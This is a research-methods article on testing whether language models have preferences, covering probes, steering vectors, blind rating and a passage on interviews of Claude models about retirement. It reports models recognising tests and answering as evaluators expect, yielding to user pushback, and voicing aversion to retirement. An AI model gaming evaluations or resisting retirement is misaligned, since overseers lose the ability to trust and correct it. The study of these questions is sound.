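Developers train models to decline harmful requests, so a model that never chooses "design a lethal virus" may be averse to the task or may be applying a refusal rule triggered by certain words. Researchers can test this with requests that sound more or less harmful than they are. "How do I kill a frozen process?" sounds violent but is harmless, while a polite request for a stranger's daily movements may not be. A model averse to harm should be more willing to answer the first than the second, and a model reacting to words should show the opposite pattern. A well-trained refusal rule might produce the same pattern as an aversion, so researchers should also offer the model an unfamiliar way to avoid the task, such as spending part of a budget to remove it from a queue.

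Disclaimers create the opposite problem, since a model may deny having preferences only because its developers trained it to. In one experiment in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) pushed the internal activity of the open model OLMo-2-32B in a direction associated with distress and dread while it wrote. They told the model only that an "adjustment" was in place and gave it a tool to clear the adjustment. The model used the tool on about 35% of turns, compared with 7% when the push was in a random direction and 4% to 5% when it was towards pleasant states. In one conversation, the model cleared the adjustment in the same turn that it wrote that, as an AI, it had no personal experiences. Whether or not the state felt like anything, the disclaimer did not match what the model did. A denial should count as evidence only if the model also passes up chances to act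 on the preference it denies.

### The typical answer

A network that learned to predict text could answer "which task would you rather do?" with whatever a person, or an AI system, would usually say. To test this, researchers can ask it which task somebody else would rather do.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, studied behaviour rather than preference. They measured how 12 model set-ups behaved in nine evaluations, such as how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user pushes back, and asked each model to predict its own rates. Even when the prompt included the exact test questions, the predictions correlated with behaviour at only 0.24. Predictions about "capable AI agents in general" did at least as well (0.28), and the average of the other models' self-predictions did better (0.35). The predictions seem to reflect some information about AI assistants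 in general but little about the particular model. Asking about "you" did clearly lower the predicted rates of harmful behaviour, by 15 percentage points compared with asking about a generic agent.

For preferences, the informative items are those where a model gives different answers about "you" and "a typical assistant". If a model predicts that most assistants would take the poem but that it would take the spreadsheet, and it then takes the spreadsheet, a guess about the typical answer can't explain the choice. Matching answers don't prove that the model is guessing, since it may share the typical preference.

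### Agreement with the asker

Claude models chose changes to their own circumstances more often when the question came from a "model welfare team". A hint in the opposite direction would help show whether they were trying to please. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) uses opposite hints on a larger scale. It plants hints about the user's outlook in 100 scenarios, for example that the user is liberal or conservative. The hints appear in, for example, a profile, old emails or browsing history, and every scenario also has a version with no hint.

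The dataset is designed to test whether a model's written reasoning mentions the influence of the hints, but the same structure suits a preference study. The version without a hint shows which answer the model gives when it has less to agree with. This is only a partial control, because a model can infer what a user wants from the question alone.

### Recognising a test

Users rarely ask whether an asteroid strike would be better than a kayak, so a model may recognise the question as a test and give the answer it expects evaluators to want. Researchers often look for signs of this in the model's written reasoning, but *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes between a model representing internally that it is being tested and stating this in its reasoning, and either can occur without the other. Reasoning that doesn't mention a test is therefore weak evidence that the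 model hasn't recognised one.

In the paper's experiments, strengthening the internal representation made models more likely to mention that they were being evaluated. A preference researcher could strengthen and weaken it in the same way and see whether the choices change. The adjustments would have to be small, because large ones damage the model. Qwen3-32B, for example, returned empty replies at some settings. Outsiders can't access the internals of closed models, so the best substitute there is to embed the choice in work that looks ordinary.

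### A calculation or a rule

Newer models increasingly handle gambles by calculating expected value, which can look like a settled attitude to risk. Mazeika and colleagues tried to rule out arithmetic as the explanation by using lotteries that state no probabilities, such as "A Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028", which leaves open which Democrat wins. In more capable models, the utility of this outcome was closer to the average utility of the individual candidates winning, weighted by their chances. They conclude that the models do more than put numbers into a formula.

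A model may still be calculating, but calculation requires values. The prompt supplies them when the options are sums of money, but the model has to supply its own when the options are politicians, and those values may well be preferences. Choices without numbers are therefore more informative about preferences than gambles over tokens.

Simpler rules can be harder to spot. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) asked 30 models to choose between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years. When the money had to arrive within one to five years, only the $20,000 made sense. Qwen3-4B, the small model at the centre of the study, chose the larger sum about half the time, mostly because it kept choosing the option in the same position. Several leading models and the smaller Claude models chose correctly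 at least 95% of the time, but the smaller Claude models were using a yes-or-no rule that failed when the deadlines were longer. Choices over the original range of deadlines could not have shown whether a model was following this rule or understood when the money would be useful.

### A played character

The remaining explanation is that the model is playing a role, and the best-known evidence for this comes from models' apparent preference for themselves. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) gave models 16 words, half good ("love", "peace") and half bad ("war", "failure"), and asked them to write one of two names, such as GPT or Gemini, after each. GPT-4o gave nearly all the good words to GPT on its public website, but the preference disappeared when the model was used through the programming interface, where no hidden instruction tells it what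 it is.

This accident let the researchers choose the model's identity. They added one line of instructions, either true ("You are ChatGPT") or false ("You are Gemini Flash"), and ran each version 240 times. In January 2026 they repeated the experiment with four open models. The table shows the average share of words that favoured the model's real name, meaning good words given to that name or bad words given to its rival. A share of 50% would mean no preference.

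| Model | Rival | Told its real name | Told it was the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Gemini | 94% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT | 99% | 56% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen | 64% | 6% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | Llama | 99% | 32% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Mistral | 96% | 61% |
| Mistral Large 3 | DeepSeek | 91% | 39% |

The effect extended to Kingo, a model the researchers had made up. When GPT-4o was told it was Kingo, it gave Kingo almost every good word. The claimed identity also affected advice. When GPT-4o was told it was ChatGPT, it rated a medical chatbot powered by GPT slightly safer than one powered by Gemini (4.77 against 4.61 on a seven-point scale). When it was told it was Gemini, it rated the Gemini version safer (5.12 against 4.57).

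If the model's choice changes with its claimed identity, "GPT-4o prefers GPT" is the wrong description. Brand loyalty from training can't be the main cause, since one false sentence about the model's identity reverses the choice, and no training text could have taught a model to like Kingo. The model consistently favours whatever "I" currently refers to. That could be a stable preference with a changeable object, like that of a player who changes teams every season but always wants their own team to win. It could also be a performance, in which the model writes what ChatGPT or Kingo would write.

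Lehr and colleagues argue against role-play as the explanation on two grounds. Instructions to be "neutral and unbiased" lowered GPT-4o's share only from 94% to 84% and left Gemini's at 99%. Models also linked words such as "me" with good words when they had no assigned identity. Neither point seems decisive. People stay biased when told not to be, so a faithful portrayal of a biased character would too. Human writing also links "me" with "good", so a model could have learned that as the typical answer. A sharper test would tell the model that it is Kingo and that Kingo thinks poorly of itself. If the model still gave Kingo the good words, role-play alone would not explain the result.

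Merely mentioning a name explains little of the effect. GPT-4o's preference for GPT was always far weaker when it was told "You are not ChatGPT" than when it was told "You are ChatGPT". In two of six comparisons, though, a model favoured itself slightly more when told it was not itself than when told it was not the rival.

Other experiments also suggest that favouritism can come from the visible label. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) deliberately mislabelled the models in a group and found that favouritism followed the label rather than the true model. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), judges without labels showed no significant preference for their own selections once the analysis accounted for quality and for how strict each judge was, but explicit labels brought the bias back.

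Without author labels, a model that appears to prefer its own work can simply be responding to style. In *Style, Not Self* (2026), Claude Haiku chose its own code over DeepSeek's 75% of the time. But Gemini and DeepSeek also chose Haiku's code about 64% of the time when judging the same pairs, and Haiku's extra 12 points came from surface features that an editor could remove.

Labels don't always matter, either. *Structured but Fragile* (2026) swapped the model names on cybersecurity plans, and an evaluator's score for a plan carrying its own name changed by 0.0 on average. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) found that models accepted correct fixes to their own drafts about as readily as a fresh model did, although the experiment could have missed a difference of up to 13 percentage points. Labels may have mattered less in these studies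 because the models had something to judge besides a name, unlike in the word task. The studies also used different models, and those in Lehr and colleagues' main experiments were unusually uncertain in identifying themselves. The reasoning models that Lehr and colleagues checked nearly always identified their own model family correctly, so a false name might affect them less.

### Can a model explain its own choice?

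Asking the model why it picked an option may not help researchers choose among these explanations, because experiments on choice blindness suggest that the reply may have little to do with the cause. In the original experiment, psychologists asked people to choose between two faces, secretly swapped the photographs and asked them to justify the choice. Most people didn't notice the swap and gave reasons for preferring a face they had turned down.

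Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, repeated this with people who compared AI replies, as annotators do when companies train models. The fifty participants noticed 9% of the 200 swaps. One participant, who had chosen between replies about why Lucifer is called the morning star, was shown the rejected reply as their own choice and praised it as specific and accurate, though it wrongly described Lucifer as a planet.

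Wu then tested 15 models. After each model chose between two replies and gave its reasons, the experimenter answered as if the model had chosen the other one: "Great, so you preferred Response A." Nine models almost always objected, accepting the false statement at most 1.5% of the time. The other six accepted it in 4% to 33% of cases. DeepSeek-V3, for instance, first called a reply unhelpful and repetitive, then praised the same reply as focused and clear.

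Some of the models that objected were relying on their earlier reasons, which were still in the conversation. When Wu had the models give only a letter for their first choice, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. The rate also rose significantly in three other models, while six kept objecting almost every time. Those six could have objected by rereading the two replies and judging them again, so even a correct objection doesn't show that a model has access to what caused its first choice.

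Models also changed their choices under open pressure. The typical model did so 91% of the time when the experimenter described its choice correctly but pushed it to change. Both effects matter for interviews about preferences, where a questioner may summarise the model's earlier answer and ask it to elaborate. A small error in the summary could lead the model to confidently explain a preference it never expressed.

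A model's explanation for its choice is better treated as a hypothesis than as evidence. If a model's stated reason for choosing the poem is that it was short, the researcher can make the poem long and ask again in a new conversation. If the choice stays the same, the stated reason was probably wrong or incomplete.

### Reading a preference inside the network

With open models, researchers can look for the cause of a consistent choice inside the network. An internal classifier is a simple formula that predicts something from a network's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Mazeika and colleagues trained classifiers to predict an outcome's utility from the model's activations as it processed that outcome. In larger models, the predicted utilities accounted for the model's choices almost as well as utilities fitted to the choices themselves.

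If a model always prefers poems to spreadsheets, a classifier that detects only the topic will predict its choices. To check for this, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) compared the classifiers in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* with others trained on a separate network that only encodes what a text is about. On new tasks, their classifiers' predictions correlated with the model's utilities at 0.87 for Gemma-3-27B and 0.94 for Qwen-3.5-122B, and both classifiers outperformed the comparison.

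They also kept the tasks the same and changed the model's preferences. An instruction such as "you adore cheese" raised the classifier's scores for tasks about cheese, and the increase closely matched the change in the model's choices. When Gemma played an evil character, the classifier scored harmful replies above harmless ones, but the comparison classifier did not show this reversal. Qwen showed no clean reversal. At least in Gemma, the classifier seems to detect something closer to the model's own evaluation than to a topic such as cooking.

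Even so, a classifier shows that the information is present, not that the model uses it. A car's speedometer lets a passenger predict when the car will arrive, but moving the needle by hand doesn't make the car go faster. To find out whether a pattern of activity drives the choice, researchers have to change the pattern and see whether the choice changes.

### Changing the choice from inside

One way to do this is to build a steering vector, a direction in the space of activations. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes a simple method. Researchers run a question such as "10 dollars now or 100 dollars after one week?" through the network twice, once with each answer filled in. They subtract one set of activations from the other and combine the differences from 250 such samples. They can then add the resulting vector to the network's activations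 while it answers new questions.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues used this approach to increase or decrease Qwen3-4B's patience. A network processes text in successive layers. Their classifier was best at telling short-term and long-term answers apart at layer 26, with 99% accuracy, but steering at that layer had only a weak effect. Steering worked best at layer 22, where it multiplied the odds of a long-term answer by about 3.4, enough to raise a 50% chance to 77%.

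In Gilg and colleagues' experiments, the gap was wider. Adding the classifier's direction to one task's text and subtracting it from the other's moved Gemma's chance of choosing the first task from about 1% to 99%, while a random direction of the same size had no effect. A similar intervention had no comparable effect in Qwen, whose classifier was more accurate. A researcher with only the classifiers would have picked Qwen as the stronger case. The method may be at fault, though, because Qwen routes text through different parts of the network and intervening at one layer may not be enough.

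Being able to steer a choice doesn't prove that a preference produced it. English speakers usually say "men and women", not "women and men", and *Behavioral and Representational Evidence of Binomial Ordering Preferences in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the strength of this habit in a model can be read from its activations and changed by altering them. Few people would take this habit as evidence that the model wants men to come first. Any disposition in a network has some internal cause, so finding one that can steer the choice isn't enough to show a preference. The researcher also has to show that it responds to how good an option is and doesn't just make certain words more likely.

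The main experiment by Berg and Kaiser has several controls of this kind. A model visited two places with meaningless names, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2, and wrote a few sentences about each visit without any steering. The researchers then ran the text through the model again and steered the model towards a pleasant or unpleasant state during the passages about one zone. They then switched the steering off and asked the model which zone it would continue in. The text was the same in every condition, and only the stored results of the model's earlier processing differed.

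Five of seven open models leaned towards the zone they had processed in a pleasant state and away from the one processed in an unpleasant state, and stronger steering had a larger effect. The effect reversed when the models were asked which zone to avoid. If steering had only made the models more likely to name one zone, it would have pushed both answers the same way. Steering along directions for unrelated contrasts, such as indoor versus outdoor, had smaller effects.

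In OLMo-2-32B, the link between state and choice was almost absent after pretraining and appeared mainly during later training on pairs of better and worse replies. The direction hardly changed between the two stages. Training seems to have connected an existing representation of good and bad to the model's choices.

This is strong evidence that an inner state can cause a choice, but the researchers created that state, so the result doesn't show that a model's everyday preferences work the same way. It is also unclear whether the state is the model's own. Steering passages about visits by a woman called Maya moved the model's choice just as much, and also changed its prediction for Sam, who had never been to either zone. The model seems to have learned that the zone is good, not that it had enjoyed being there.

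### Three positions and what would move them

Some people hold that a preference is just a reliable pattern of choice. Dennett comes close to this view, since he attributes desires wherever doing so best predicts behaviour. Mazeika and colleagues hold it. They infer that value systems have emerged because one set of utilities fits the choices, and they offer the classifiers as further support. Nothing inside the network could refute this position, but a simpler explanation could weaken its claim about a particular model. If "picks the longer description" predicts new choices better than "prefers kayaks", there is no reason to attribute a preference for kayaks to the model. If a pattern holds in forced choices but disappears under other instruments, someone with this view should also claim a much narrower preference.

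Representationalists about desire hold that a preference requires an inner state that causes the choice. Gilg and colleagues have turned this view into three conditions: an internal representation must predict choices across tasks, change when the preference changes, and alter choices when researchers alter it. They accept a looser sense of "preference", but also want to know whether models have this kind of state. Gemma met all three conditions, while Qwen has yet to meet the third. There would be reason to doubt that Gemma has a preference in this sense if the representation stopped working outside pairwise choices, or if it tracked something like willingness to comply. The second possibility is of some concern, since steering along the representation also raised Gemma's compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 65%. But steering hard the opposite way made Gemma refuse harmless requests,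 and steering hard in the positive direction made it turn down work as beneath it, which doesn't look like simple obedience.

The third position is that the preference belongs to a character and not to the model. Marks and colleagues defend a version of this, comparing the network to an actor or author with a huge repertoire that includes the Assistant. Gilg and colleagues lean toward this position too, suggesting that characters are better candidates than models for having interests of their own because characters' preferences are more consistent.

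The way to challenge this position is to look for a preference that survives every change of character, including characters written to lack it. Gilg and colleagues looked for something similar across seven characters and found no clear sign of it. They did find a shared mechanism. Gemma's evil character had preferences that ran slightly against the Assistant's (a correlation of −0.15), yet the classifier trained on the Assistant still predicted them to some extent (0.24). Steering along the Assistant's direction changed every character's choices. It could even make the evil character choose helpful tasks, so it did more than strengthen the script. The characters therefore seem to share a way of marking options as good but disagree about which options are good.

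An author who writes both heroes and villains might work like that, so this fits the third position fairly well. The finding may not hold for larger models or for characters built in by training. In a comparison of Qwen's default Assistant with a version trained to be a sadist, a classifier from one did not work on the other. The near-zero match between Hermes 3 and Llama 3.1 70B, which differ only in their post-training, also fits the third position, though noise may explain it.

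## Why should raters be blind to the experimental condition, and how is that done?

Most of the experiments so far end in an answer that software can read, such as a letter or a number out of ten. A program called a parser extracts the answer and counts it the same way whichever model or condition it came from. Other answers need judgement. If a model says in an interview that it is at peace with its retirement, then adds that it would have liked to see how its users' projects turned out, someone has to decide whether that counts as reluctance. The same problem arises when a model does a task but complains about it, or deflects a question with a joke.

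A rater is the person or model who makes these decisions, and rating is blind if the rater doesn't know which experimental condition produced the text. For example, a study might test whether models resist retirement more when they learn that their weights will be deleted. A rater who expects this effect may read the remark about users' projects as reluctance if the transcript is labeled "deletion condition", but as politeness if it is labeled "control condition". The study could then find an effect even if the models' answers were the same in both conditions.

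### Horses, rats and apes

In the early twentieth century, a horse called Clever Hans tapped out the answers to sums with a hoof by responding to unintended bodily cues from his questioner. Blind rating would not have exposed this, because anyone could have counted the taps correctly. The remedy was to use a questioner who didn't know the answer.

Robert Rosenthal's experiments in the 1960s showed that experimenters' expectations can also affect research on animals. In one experiment, students recorded better maze runs from rats they believed had been bred to run mazes well, although all the rats were normal and randomly assigned. The students may have handled the "bright" rats more gently or scored their borderline runs more generously. Blind scoring would prevent the generous scoring but not the gentler handling.

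To estimate how much blinding matters, Holman, Head and colleagues (2015), in *Evidence of Experimental Bias in the Life Sciences*, compared 83 pairs of similar blind and non-blind experiments in evolutionary biology. The non-blind study found the larger effect in 53 pairs, and non-blind effects were about 27% larger on average. That estimate is imprecise, since the 95% interval for the difference runs from almost nothing to nearly twice the estimate. The paired studies could also differ in ways other than blinding. Clinical trials in which blind and non-blind assessors examined the same patients provide stronger evidence. In three reviews of such trials that Holman and colleagues cite, the non-blind assessors exaggerated the benefit of treatment by 27%, 36% and 68%.

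Observer bias is strongest when researchers expect a particular result, measure something subjective and have an incentive to confirm their predictions. Interviews about a model's attitude to its retirement can easily meet all three conditions.

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) argue that AI research risks repeating the mistakes of the scientists who tried to teach language to apes in the 1960s and 1970s. They discuss research on scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that developers did not intend, but their argument applies equally to research on preferences. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Her trainers, who had raised her like a child, recorded such signs without asking how often they would occur by chance.

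The psychologist Herb Terrace instead recorded every interaction with another chimpanzee, Nim. He found from the videos that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim's signs. Nim's 16-sign "sentence" began "Give orange me give eat orange me eat orange", which looks more like a repeated request than a grammatical sentence.

A striking quotation from a model interview is an anecdote, much like the report of an ape signing "water bird". A model that gives thousands of replies will produce some moving ones, and a researcher who picks them out shows only that they occurred. Researchers have less excuse for relying on anecdotes about models than about apes, because they can repeat the same model interview hundreds of times and score every reply.

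### How much a label changes a judgement

Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, measured how author labels affect raters' judgments. They took 30 passages, in English translation, from a book in which the French writer Raymond Queneau retells one story about a bus journey in 99 styles, and had GPT-4 write its own version in each of the 30 styles. Then 556 people and 13 AI models judged whether Queneau's or GPT-4's passage better matched the style, such as a sonnet or Cockney speech. Some comparisons had no author labels, some had true labels, and some had swapped labels. The table shows how often the raters chose GPT-4's passage.

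| Raters | No labels | True labels | Swapped labels | Swapped minus true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 13.7 points |
| Models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% | 34.3 points |

The passages were the same throughout, so the labels caused the shifts. Both kinds of rater favoured whichever passage they thought a human had written. The researchers also report the shift as Cohen's h, which compares two proportions p₁ and p₂:

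h = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂

By convention, an h of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. It was 0.28 for people and 0.70 for models.

The last column combines the effects of a true label and a false one. A study that doesn't hide its labels is closer to the comparison between no labels and true labels, where GPT-4's share fell by 7.5 points among people and 19.6 among models.

When Haverals and Martin replaced the labels with "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", the models showed a bias of about the same size. This suggests that the bias wasn't just a response to Queneau's name, which could be informative because he invented these exercises.

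These figures may not apply to preference studies. Without labels, the models chose each author's passages about equally often, and a label has the most influence when the choice is close. A label in a preference study would also name a model or a condition instead of a human or an AI. The raters were models available in the first half of 2025, so newer ones may behave differently. Still, the experiment is good evidence that model raters need to be blinded too, since their bias was two and a half times as large as the human raters'.

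### Preparing the transcripts

Suppose a researcher has 200 interviews with a model about retirement, half of which mention deletion, and wants to know whether mentioning deletion makes the model more reluctant.

1. Write the rubric (the scoring instructions) before reading any transcripts, and include it in the preregistration. "Sounds reluctant" is too vague. "Asks for a delay", "proposes an alternative" and "states a wish to continue" are easier to score consistently.
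2. Separate the interviewer's job from the rater's. The interviewer usually has to know the condition. The raters should know neither the condition nor the hypothesis.
3. Remove the names of models and developers, dates, system instructions and any sentence in which the model repeats what it was told about deletion. Use the same placeholder for every cut, and make similar cuts in the control transcripts so that the gaps don't reveal the condition.
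4. Give each transcript a random code and shuffle them all together. Someone who does no rating should keep the key until the scores are final.
5. Mix in decoys. Conversations on other subjects make it harder to guess what the study is about. A few transcripts in which a model had instructions to act reluctant show whether the raters can recognise reluctance, and a few duplicates show whether they are consistent.
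6. Have at least two raters score every transcript independently, and measure their agreement.
7. After the scoring, ask the raters to guess each transcript's condition and explain what gave it away.

"Blind" can mean several things, so a paper should specify who knew what. *Reporting animal research*, which explains the widely used ARRIVE guidelines, lists four stages at which people can be blinded: allocating subjects to groups, running the experiment, assessing the outcome and analysing the data. In the example, software could allocate the interviews and the analyst could work with conditions labelled X and Y, so only the interviewer would need to know the condition.

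It is unclear how many preference studies use blind raters. Reviews of some older fields have found that blinding is uncommon. Holman and colleagues cite one survey in which 6.3% of 960 animal behaviour studies were blind and another in which the data collector was blind in 24% of 2,220 medical experiments on animals.

### Measuring agreement

Suppose two raters label the same 100 replies as reluctant or not.

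| | Rater 2: reluctant | Rater 2: not reluctant |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: reluctant | 15 | 5 |
| Rater 1: not reluctant | 10 | 70 |

They agree on 85 replies, but they would agree on many of these by chance. Rater 1 calls 20% of replies reluctant and Rater 2 calls 25% reluctant. If they assigned these labels at random, they would agree on 0.20 × 0.25 + 0.80 × 0.75 = 65% of replies. Cohen's kappa, the same correction for chance that applies to paraphrased questions, is

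κ = (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) = 0.57

The table also shows why 85% is misleading. At least one rater saw reluctance in 30 replies, and the raters agreed on only half of those.

Raters can also agree because they share a bias. Suppose two raters know the condition, ignore the text, and each call 80% of the deletion transcripts and 20% of the control transcripts reluctant. They would agree 68% of the time. Each calls half of all the transcripts reluctant, so chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.36. Within either condition, chance agreement is 68%, the same as their actual agreement, so kappa is zero. Researchers should therefore report kappa for each condition as well as overall. A kappa near zero within every condition may mean that the raters are responding to the condition instead of the replies.

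### When the style gives it away

Removing names may not be enough to blind raters, because a model's style can identify it. *What Claude Saw Below*, an essay about strange outputs from Claude, notes that even when Claude played a user, its writing was full of its favourite expressions, such as "load-bearing" and "genuinely". Anyone who uses Claude every day might recognise it from a paragraph. Laboratory scientists have a similar problem when a drug has a noticeable colour or smell. *Rigor Me This*, a guide to reporting laboratory studies, recommends explaining in the paper how the experimenter could tell the groups apart.

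If the study compares an older Claude model with a newer one, the writing style may reveal the condition to raters. This isn't a problem when one model produced all 200 interviews, because its style is the same in both conditions and gives raters no information about deletion.

Another model could rewrite every transcript in a neutral style, but it might also remove the hesitations and qualifications that the raters are looking for. It is safer to rewrite only some of the transcripts and have different raters score the original and rewritten versions. If the difference between the models shrinks in the rewritten versions, either the style was biasing the raters or the rewriting removed real signs of reluctance. Rewriting the decoys with known reluctance in the same way would help show which.

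The raters' guesses about the condition show whether the blinding worked. With 200 transcripts split evenly between two conditions, someone guessing at random would get between 86 and 114 right about 95% of the time. A score of 130 would mean something distinguishes the conditions. It could be a cue the researcher failed to remove or the effect itself, since a rater could guess the condition from the model's reluctance if deletion makes it more reluctant. The raters' explanations help to separate these cases. An explanation such as "It mentioned its weights" suggests a leftover cue, and one such as "it kept asking for more time" suggests the effect.

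The researcher can also adapt Haverals and Martin's design to find out how much a leak would distort the scores. A separate group of raters would score some of the transcripts with randomly assigned condition labels. If the labels barely change the scores, imperfect blinding is a minor problem. If they change the scores by as much as the study's main effect, the researcher can't rely on that effect unless the blinding held. In some designs the condition can't be hidden, and *EthoCRED*, a framework for assessing studies of how pollutants affect animal behaviour, does not automatically treat an unblinded study as unreliable.

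### Models as raters

Hundreds of long interviews take people weeks to score, so researchers often use a model as the rater. Removing the names doesn't fully blind a model either, since it can respond to the style of models from its own family. Researchers can address this by using raters from several developers and measuring the bias. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a benchmark of language proficiency, scores translations with a panel of models from three providers, measures how far the judges favour their own output and checks the panel against professional annotators. Anthropic similarly advises researchers to calibrate model graders against human experts, report the agreement and consider using a different model from the ones they are testing.

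Model raters also react to how a researcher presents the text. In *Does the Judge Prefer English?*, Yin (2026) gave four models 419 pairs of answers in which one answer was objectively better. Translating a pair into Chinese, or a mixture of Chinese and English, changed 10.7% to 14.4% of the verdicts, and all four models were most accurate in English. When they compared an answer with its own translation, they usually called a tie and otherwise chose the Chinese version more often, so they weren't simply favouring English. Some of the changed verdicts may be due to faulty translations, but the rate was still 9.1% to 13.8% after Yin excluded 19 suspicious items. In a preference study, a condition that changes the language or layout of the replies could therefore change their scores even if the model's attitude stays the same.

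A model can give the same result when a rating is repeated and still be a poor rater. Lin (2026), in *Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient*, tested this in a preregistered study. The study used interviews with 189 people who had also completed an eight-item questionnaire about depression symptoms, so Lin could check the ratings against their answers. Lin combined 11 open models with different instructions, answer formats and scoring rules to make 880 raters, each of which rated every interview. Lin then measured how well each rater ranked people above the questionnaire's screening threshold over people below it, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

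Each rater's scores for different symptoms agreed closely with each other. The typical rater had a Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of this consistency, of 0.91 out of a maximum of 1. But across raters, consistency had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.02, then −0.06 in a further 86 interviews). A model can score every symptom from one overall impression of a person, so the scores agree whether or not the impression is right. Consistency correlated more strongly with accuracy when Lin compared different set-ups of the same model (0.51, then 0.34 in the further interviews).

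Agreement across different wordings of the rating instructions was a much better guide to accuracy, with a correlation of 0.71 across raters and 0.67 in the further interviews. It was more useful for identifying bad raters than for finding the best one, and choosing each model's steadiest set-up gave no better results than a sensible default with plain wording and numerical answers.

Some trivial choices had large effects. When Lin reversed the answer letters, so that "A" meant "nearly every day" instead of "not at all", the share of people that a model flagged as depressed typically changed by 21 percentage points. Raters that ranked people almost equally well could also differ greatly in how many they flagged. Typical set-ups of Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B scored 0.81 and 0.80 on ranking, but the first would flag 24 people out of 100 and the second 80.

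In a preference study, a difference in leniency like this could look like a change in the models' attitudes. If Qwen rated interviews with older Claude models and Mistral rated those with newer ones, the newer models might seem far more reluctant to retire even if attitudes hadn't changed. Every rater should therefore score transcripts from every model and condition.

Lin could correct much of the leniency by resetting each rater's threshold using 40 people with known questionnaire scores. This raised accuracy from 61% to 75% and cut disagreement between raters from 40% to 20%. Preference researchers have no such questionnaire, so they have to use experts' ratings or decoys. These can show that a rater recognises reluctance in a text, but not that the reluctance reflects a preference.

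In another of Lin's checks, the models saw only the interviewer's side of the conversation and still ranked people slightly better than chance (0.59), because follow-up questions depend on the answers. An interviewer who knows which model they are interviewing may reveal even more. Researchers can test for this by showing some raters only the questions and asking them to guess the model's attitude.

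### Interviews about retirement

Anima Labs, a non-profit institute in San Francisco, interviewed 14 Claude models about their own retirement for a project called *Still Alive*. Three other models, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, conducted about 630 interviews. The institute gave these interviewers different outlooks and varied their tone. Anima Labs reports that all current Claude models prefer to continue and are averse to ending, whichever interviewer they had. The interviewer affected the models' attitudes to retirement more than their attitudes to the end of the conversation.

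Using several interviewers is a good safeguard against the Clever Hans problem, because a cue from one of them is less likely to affect the whole study. It doesn't protect against raters who expect to find aversion. Anima Labs' *field briefing* (2026) lists 20 axes for the evaluation and a filter for inadequate interviews, but no scoring method, so readers can't tell who or what scored the answers, or whether the scorers knew which model's answers they were reading.

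Blind rating matters here because Anima Labs has a strong view about the result. It campaigns against retiring models, and it argues in its essay on evaluation methods that if Claude has something like emotions, the absence of negative states is "likely indicative of insufficiently sensitive evals". A scorer who shares that view could take open distress as evidence of aversion and calm answers as evidence of suppression. Anthropic retires the models, so it has an interest in the opposite result, and its own interviews need the same safeguards.

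The two organisations disagree most clearly about Claude Sonnet 3.6. The model seemed broadly neutral about its retirement in Anthropic's pilot interview, but in *Still Alive* it scored highest of any model for aversion to retirement. Anima Labs attributes the discrepancy to how Anthropic conducts its evaluations. It may be right, but the scoring could also be responsible. Having the same blind raters score both sets of transcripts could help to separate these explanations. If they found Anthropic's interview neutral and Anima's full of aversion, the difference would lie in the interviews themselves. If they found the two much alike, at least one organisation's interpretation would be wrong.

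Anima Labs would probably object to using outsiders or other models as raters. It argues that evaluators need long conversations and expertise, that a model's first reply is the most sensitive to the prompt, and that model judges have biases of their own. An expert may notice guardedness that a newcomer would miss. But an expert who knows Sonnet 3.6 well enough to do this will also recognise its style, and so can't be blind to which model they are rating.

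A study could use both experts and outsiders as raters. Neither group would know the interviewer or the condition, and the outsiders would not know the model either. If only the experts found aversion, they might be noticing something real or finding what they expected. Decoys written in Sonnet 3.6's style, but with no sign of reluctance, would help distinguish between these explanations. If the experts scored the decoys as averse too, their expectations would be the more likely explanation.

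Anima Labs publishes its transcripts, so other researchers could remove the models' names, shuffle the transcripts and score them again without conducting new interviews. If raters who couldn't identify the models still found Sonnet 3.6 the most averse, the original scorers' expectations would be unlikely to explain its high score.

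## What should be fixed before the data are collected?

Blind rating keeps a rater's expectations out of the scores, but the researcher still has to choose the prompts, the scoring rule and much else. Suppose a preference study could use any of four prompt formats, three scoring rules, two ways of treating refusals and two sets of outcomes. That makes 4 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 48 possible analyses. A researcher could defend any of them, but a paper usually reports one.

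If the model has no preference and each analysis has a 5% chance of showing one anyway, two or three of the 48 will probably show one. If the analyses were independent, the chance of at least one false result would be 1 − 0.95⁴⁸, or 91%. Real analyses overlap, so the chance is lower, but still well above 5%. This can happen without dishonesty. A researcher who rewrites a prompt because the answers look odd, and stops when they look sensible, has tried several options and kept the one that matched expectations.

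Psychologists call this p-hacking, after the p-value used to judge statistical significance. The usual remedy is preregistration, a dated public record of the hypotheses, methods and decision rules, made before the data are collected.

### Why studies of models are especially exposed

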